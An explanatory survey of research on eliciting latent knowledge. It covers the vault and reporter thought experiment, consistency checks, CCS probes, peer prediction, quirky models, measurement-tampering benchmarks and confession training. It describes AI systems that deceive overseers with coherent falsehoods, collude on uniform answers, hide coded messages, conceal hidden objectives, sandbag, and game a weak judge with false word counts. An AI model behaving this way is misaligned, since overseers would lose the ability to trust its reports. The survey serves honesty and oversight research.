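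If the two policies score equally well, other features of training decide which one the model learns. Christiano expects the instrumental policy to have a shorter description, because honesty needs extra machinery to translate unfamiliar representations into words. But the instrumental policy takes more computation, since the model has to work out the truth and then decide what to say. A weak model might also predict its trainers' reactions so poorly that honesty scores better, though this advantage would shrink as models improved. Christiano presents the argument as informal and thinks there is a reasonable chance of finding a solution in one of its gaps.

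### The vault and the reporter

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) turned this worry into a research problem. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond by operating the machinery of a high-security building. Part of the AI, the predictor, uses camera footage and a possible sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. The AI then searches for actions whose predicted footage people like.

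Many of these sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One sequence might let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. The footage would look fine, so rewarding good footage would encourage deceptive inflation. But the predictor could hardly predict that footage without representing the tampering somewhere. More cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues don't want safety to depend on adding sensors faster than the AI finds ways to fool them.

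They propose adding a "reporter", a second output that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People would train it on scenes simple enough for them to know the answer. Two very different reporters would answer every training question correctly. The direct translator finds the predictor's representation of the diamond and puts it into words. The human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the footage and the actions, and reports that.

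| Scene | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The thief fails | Diamond | "It's there" | "It's there" |
| The thief succeeds openly | Empty pedestal | "It's gone" | "It's gone" |
| The thief leaves a convincing picture | Diamond | "It's gone" | "It's there" |

The training scenes are all like the top two rows, because people can't correctly label scenes like the bottom one. If the labellers ever make a mistake, the human simulator scores better because it makes the same mistake.

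### Training strategies and their counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues reject a training strategy if they can describe one plausible case in which it would produce a dishonest reporter. A strategy that fails this demanding standard might still work most of the time.

One strategy is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label the footage correctly. Suppose a person could think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera. The viewers think of only a few, so they miss the one the operator exploits. A reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer would get the wrong answer in training. The counterexample is a reporter that simulates a viewer who checks all hundred weaknesses. It would pass every training case but still miss an attack that depends on physics no person knows.

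AI assistants trained through debate or amplification could teach the operator more physics. But Christiano's doubts about those methods apply here too. The predictor might learn how proteins fold, for example, far more easily than people and their assistants could work it out.

Another strategy is to penalise reporters that rely on later stages of the predictor's computation, because the predictor has to work out what happens to the diamond before it can work out the final footage. This fails if the thief tampers with the camera first and decides afterwards whether to steal the diamond, since what people will believe is then settled before the diamond's fate is. A reporter could save time by answering "it's there" as soon as it found either that the diamond would be safe or that people would think so.

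The Alignment Research Center, which published the 2021 report, later held a contest for new strategies and received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* describes one based on continuity. A thief raises a screen in front of the camera in one second, then in half a second on the next attempt, and so on, until the screen goes up between two frames and the camera misses it. The direct translator gives nearly the same answer for every attempt, while the human simulator switches from "it's gone" to "it's there". Trainers could therefore penalise a reporter whose answer changes sharply when the predictor's internal state barely changes. But a predictor might store its knowledge as something like sentences, where inserting the word "not" barely changes the sentence but reverses its meaning. The penalty could then fall on the direct translator instead.

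More recently, *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes varying the strength of oversight during training and telling the model how strong it is. After training, users ask the model to answer as if an ideal evaluator were checking. This might produce honest answers, but it might also produce a simulation of an unusually careful viewer, which is the same counterexample that applied to the human operator.

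These counterexamples don't show that dishonest reporters are likely in practice. Christiano and colleagues found it plausible that training on easy questions would be enough, because the predictor already does most of the computation an honest reporter needs. In 2021, Christiano estimated about a 50% chance that some strategy could work in every case.

### Judging an account of what the model learned

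Imitative generalisation, another of Christiano's ideas, tries to give people the model's knowledge so that they can answer the hard questions themselves.

Suppose people have labelled photographs of dogs by breed, and every husky in them is standing on snow. Some of the new photographs that need labels show huskies on grass. An ordinary image classifier might learn that a husky is any dog with a lot of white at the bottom of the picture, because that rule fits the labelled photographs perfectly. People would find the rule absurd, and imitative generalisation uses their judgement.

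A search program looks for a written account *z* of how to label the photographs. It chooses the account with the highest value of

log P(*z*) + Σ log P(*y* | *x*, *z*).

Here P(*z*) is how plausible people find the account, and P(*y* | *x*, *z*) is the probability they would give to label *y* for photograph *x* if they accepted it. The sum covers all the labelled photographs. Suppose people find "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" 1,000 times as plausible as the rule about snow. The wolf description then scores higher unless the snow rule makes the actual labels more than 1,000 times as probable.

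The search would cover far more accounts than anyone could read, so models trained to imitate people's judgements supply both probabilities. People then use the chosen account to label some of the new photographs, and another model learns to imitate those labels.

A model's explanation of its answers may have little to do with how it reached them, whereas in imitative generalisation people make the predictions using only the account, so they can't use anything it leaves out.

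The account could be impossibly long, and some knowledge is hard to put into words. One alternative is a neural network with notes on what each part does. Someone could label a snow detector "husky detector" without making the network's predictions any worse on the original photographs. But people could reject the note if they saw that ears, tail and fur had no effect on the detector. This assumes that people can judge whether thousands of interacting notes are plausible, when they are often bad at judging much simpler claims.

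In Christiano and colleagues' counterexample for the vault, the best account might describe only the movements of atoms, without mentioning diamonds. People could use it to predict the footage extremely well but would not know which atoms made up the diamond. They would need a way to translate the account into familiar terms, which is the job they wanted the reporter to do.

### How a coherent falsehood passes consistency checks

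An overseer who can't check any single answer can still ask related questions and look for contradictions. Suppose a thief has taken the diamond and left a convincing picture.

| Question | Truth | Coherent falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| Is the diamond in the vault? | No | Yes |
| Is the vault empty? | Yes | No |
| Does the camera show the real room? | No | Yes |
| Did anyone take the diamond out? | Yes | No |

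Neither set of answers contains a contradiction. The false set fits the footage more naturally, and a human simulator would produce it without any extra computation to keep the answers consistent.

Comparing a reporter's answers across scenes is a harder test for a dishonest reporter. If two scenes are nearly identical but the tampering is visible in only one, a reporter that mentions tampering only in that scene looks suspicious. Christiano and colleagues reply that a dishonest reporter could learn to pass whatever checks people can apply. They suspect that some false story will always pass, because otherwise the checks would establish the truth without the reporter. They leave open whether finding such a story takes more computation than answering honestly.

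Contrast-consistent search (CCS) applies the same idea inside a model. It uses a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. CCS shows the model each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". The probe gives a probability to each version, p₊ and p₋, and training minimises

(p₊ + p₋ − 1)² + min(p₊, p₋)²,

added up over all the questions. The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1. The second discourages the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. Nobody has to supply correct answers, except to decide at the end which of the probe's two outputs means "true".

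Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can reach a total of zero by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions, not just the truth. Suppose somebody adds either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to each film review in a set, and the question is whether the review is positive. A probe could output p₊ = 1 and p₋ = 0 for every review with "Banana", and the reverse for every review with "Shed". Both terms would be zero every time, even though the probe's output doesn't depend on whether the review is positive.

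The theorem shows only that such probes exist, so Farquhar and colleagues tested whether training would find them. With the random words added, CCS and two other methods that used no correct answers did no better than chance at recognising positive reviews. In many runs, CCS identified the random word with 100% accuracy. When the text instead stated whether a character called Alice thought the review was positive, the methods identified Alice's opinion. This is close to the failure Christiano and colleagues feared, because the probe's output matched what somebody believed rather than the truth.

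### When two AIs check each other

Peer prediction scores a report by how well it predicts someone else's report. Economists developed it for situations like product reviews, where nobody can check whether a reviewer enjoyed the product.

Suppose two AIs separately inspect the vault. The diamond is there half the time, and each inspection is right 90% of the time. If one AI concludes that the diamond is there, the chance that the other does too is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. The overseer therefore treats a report of "present" as an 82% prediction that the other AI will also report "present", and a report of "absent" as an 82% prediction that it will report "absent". The reporting AI's score is 1 − (1 − *p*)², where *p* is the probability this prediction gave to the other AI's actual report.

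| What the AIs do | Average score |
|---|---|
| Both report what they found | 0.85 |
| One reports the opposite of what it found, the other is honest | 0.44 (for the liar) |
| Both always say "present" | 0.97 |

If each AI expects the other to be honest, it does best by being honest too. But both do even better if they always say "present", and then neither would gain by being the only one to tell the truth.

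Some versions of peer prediction compare answers across many questions and subtract the agreement that chance would produce, so giving the same answer every time earns nothing. Two human simulators could still do very well, because what a person would conclude from the footage varies from scene to scene. Working from the same footage, they would agree every time, while honest inspectors would agree only 82% of the time. Copies of one model might settle on this strategy without communicating.

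Many contest entries proposed rewarding a reporter if its answers helped a second AI with some task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state. The Alignment Research Center replied that a reporter could hide a code in its answers. For instance, people don't know what is happening on the dark side of the moon, so a reporter could give false answers about it that encode other information useful to the second AI.

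### Models with two sets of answers

Researchers can study these problems in models they have deliberately made to lie. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned 96 models to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it mentioned Bob. In the addition task, for example, the models were trained to accept a sum in Bob's case only if its first digit was one too high. The researchers calculated the correct answers or took them from labelled datasets.

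The researchers trained probes only on easy questions with Alice in the prompt, where the truth and the model's output were the same, so a probe could have learned to track either. They tested the probes on hard questions with Bob in the prompt, where the two often differed. A probe trained on Bob's answers reached an AUC of 0.53, and one trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts reached 0.87. The best method reached 0.79, which closed 75% of the gap between them.

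Probes in the middle layers of a model usually followed the truth, while those in later layers sometimes followed the false output. CCS closed 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions but only 15% when trained on all the questions. The added questions represent those that nobody can label, which is where an overseer might hope to use such a method.

Mallen and colleagues also built a detector that flags unusual activity inside a model but doesn't identify the correct answer. Trained only on Alice's easy questions, it distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an AUC of up to 0.95. An overseer could use such warnings to decide which answers to investigate.

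These results are good evidence that a model can represent a correct answer while giving a wrong one. They are much weaker evidence against the human simulator. A careful person could work out the sums or look up most of the other answers, so a probe that found a careful person's beliefs would have scored just as well.

### Detecting tampered measurements

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, built a closer match to the vault example using short generated programs. Each program starts with a list containing a diamond. Code for a "protector" and a "robber" then changes the list, and three measurements check for the diamond by its shine, hardness and printed description. In some programs the diamond is gone but all three measurements still indicate that it is present. For instance, the robber might leave an equally hard rock while other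 code makes the list always print the word "Diamond".

The detector could learn from simple programs, whose measurements were always right, and from harder ones, whose measurements might be wrong. It never received the correct answers for the harder programs, but the researchers could find those answers by running the code and looking in the list.

One of their techniques uses failed tampering. If two measurements show a diamond and the third doesn't, something has probably interfered. The researchers trained a probe to recognise these cases, then used it on programs where all three measurements were positive. This could work for a backup system with several independent checks, but only if attempts to fool the checks sometimes fail, because otherwise there would be no examples to train the probe on.

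Four techniques beat the simple baselines on the diamond programs. The paper says in one place that they came close to a detector trained on the correct answers, but in another that they came nowhere near it. On a more realistic task, judging whether a function that had passed all its tests was correct, no technique closed much of the gap. Some techniques helped on a third task, which used stories about AIs that had to reach a profit target. GPT-4 had supplied both the auditors' findings and the "truth" for that task, so success meant agreeing with GPT-4.

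### Newer ways to find hidden knowledge

More recent experiments often give a model a secret and then try to recover it. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes a model that knows the user is female but, when asked, says it has no information about the user's gender. The researchers found strong signs of the concealed fact in the model's activations while it refused to answer.

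*Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) trained models to hide a secret word and counted a method as successful if any of its ten guesses was right. This criterion is reasonable when a person can check ten candidates, but it would be little help with Alice's thoughts, where nobody could pick out the right guess.

*MechELK* (2026) looks for internal features that respond to prompts containing the correct answer, then keeps only those that causally affect whether the model expresses that answer. It recovered knowledge with an average accuracy of 84.7%, compared with 78.5% for CCS and 75.6% for an ordinary probe. On one model, its detection rate was 91.4% and its false positive rate was 12.7%. At those rates, if the model concealed something in one answer out of a hundred, only about 7% of the flagged answers would be real cases of concealment.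 The method also needs correct answers to find its features.

It can be hard to establish that a model doesn't know something. When developers try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, a process called unlearning, the model may merely stop mentioning it. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (2026) points out that there is no certain record of what a model knows, so it tests its measure on invented people and things that nobody had written about, which no model could have learned about beforehand.

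*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) adapts a test used in criminal investigations, in which a suspect is shown several items, one of which only the culprit should recognise, and the investigator looks for a different reaction to that one. With a language model, the test looks for a sign of recognition in the model's activations, so nobody has to label statements as true or false. The signal appeared when models were concealing knowledge, and it fell to the level seen for unfamiliar items after successful unlearning.

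These tests can help show that a model is hiding familiar material. But a model might recognise a false rumour about a company just as strongly as a fact, so an overseer would need another way to decide whether the material was accurate.

### Training models to admit errors

Asking models about themselves works badly. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared how models said they would behave with how they actually behaved. The average correlation was 0.04, and the models understated their harmful behaviour. Asking them which of two situations was more likely to produce a given behaviour raised the correlation to 0.22. But asking about AI assistants in general gave 0.16, so most of what the models got right was probably not specific to them.

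Models do much better when the answer is in their context and training has made them more willing to give it. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 385 factual questions. Each question appeared once with a correct answer and once with a wrong one, followed each time by a user asking whether the answer was true. The model learned to reply honestly. The researchers then gave it a hidden objective in its instructions, told it to keep this secret, and questioned it after it had finished a task.

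The original model always denied having a hidden objective, so its F1 score was 0. The fine-tuned model scored 0.98 and made false admissions in at most 1% of cases. Further questioning recovered between 28% and 100% of the objective's details, depending on the task. Training on small factual errors had also made the model more honest about a much more serious kind of concealment.

Li and colleagues knew the truth because they had written the hidden objective. The model admitted to the objective whether or not it had carried it out, so the admissions were about its instructions rather than what had happened in the world. Training had no significant effect on how often it completed the objective.

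OpenAI has tried rewarding admissions directly. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a model writes its answer and then a separate "confession" about whether the answer met each requirement. The reward for the confession depends only on its honesty, and the model keeps the reward for its answer even if it cheated.

Barak, Wu and colleagues hope that honesty will be the easiest way to earn this second reward. If a false denial would fool the judge half the time, confessing is the better choice as long as the judge can verify an honest confession more than half the time. That should be easy when the model points to exactly what it did wrong.

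One experiment tested this with a weak judge that was bad at counting. The model had to write sentences with a set number of words. It learned to put "(12)" after a sentence that didn't have 12 words, and the judge got worse at noticing failures. The same judge also scored the confessions, but their accuracy rose to nearly 100%. Once the model confessed that the count was wrong, the judge could easily confirm it.

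On other tests, models were generally more likely to admit bad behaviour after training, but they appeared to get worse at admitting that they had deliberately given wrong answers to avoid seeming too capable. Barak and colleagues found that many of these models admitted giving wrong answers but not their reason for doing so. Confessions were also less reliable when a model had made an honest mistake, and they might leave out problems that nobody had thought to ask about.

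The argument for confessions depends on the judge being able to verify them. If a vault AI confesses that the diamond has gone, a judge who has only the footage will find the confession less believable than a denial. The reward could then favour the denial, as in Christiano's original argument. Confession training might still help if a habit of honesty carried over from checkable questions to uncheckable ones.

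It could also make the model worse at its ordinary work, because the same parameters produce both answers and confessions. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by keeping an honest persona in a small add-on that stays switched off during that work. But this gives the judge no new way to check what the persona reports.

### From planted facts to facts that no one can verify

A method that can't recover a secret that researchers planted in a model is unlikely to recover one that the model acquired by itself. Success with planted secrets is weaker evidence about acquired ones, because a secret recently added by fine-tuning or a prompt may be stored in a simple form, while a model's understanding of Alice may be spread across many representations that don't match any human concept.

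The planted facts are also facts that people understand, so a direct translator and a simulation of a well-informed person would both report them correctly. To tell the two apart, researchers need questions that a competent person would get wrong with the evidence available, but whose answers the researchers know from another source.

The engineer from the backup example could run such a test by training a reporter on the answers people give after reading the log, while keeping the results of the restore tests secret. Some of the files would be corrupt even though their log entries looked normal. If the reporter identified these files as corrupt, it couldn't be simulating someone who had read only the log. If it reported them as intact, the engineer would know not to trust it.

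But the reporter could still be simulating someone who had seen everything the AI saw and understood it as well as an expert would. The engineer could rule that out only by testing the reporter on cases that would fool such an expert, and someone would also need to know the right answers to those cases. However good the tests become, a reporter that simulates the best-informed person involved in them would pass.

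Changing a model's internal state gives another kind of evidence. In *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, pushing a model's activations in the direction associated with recognition changed its answers, so the signal helped produce them. A similar result would show the engineer that the agent's report depended on an internal state the probe had found. The engineer would still have to establish that this state represented the condition of the backup, and not what the engineer was likely to believe about it.
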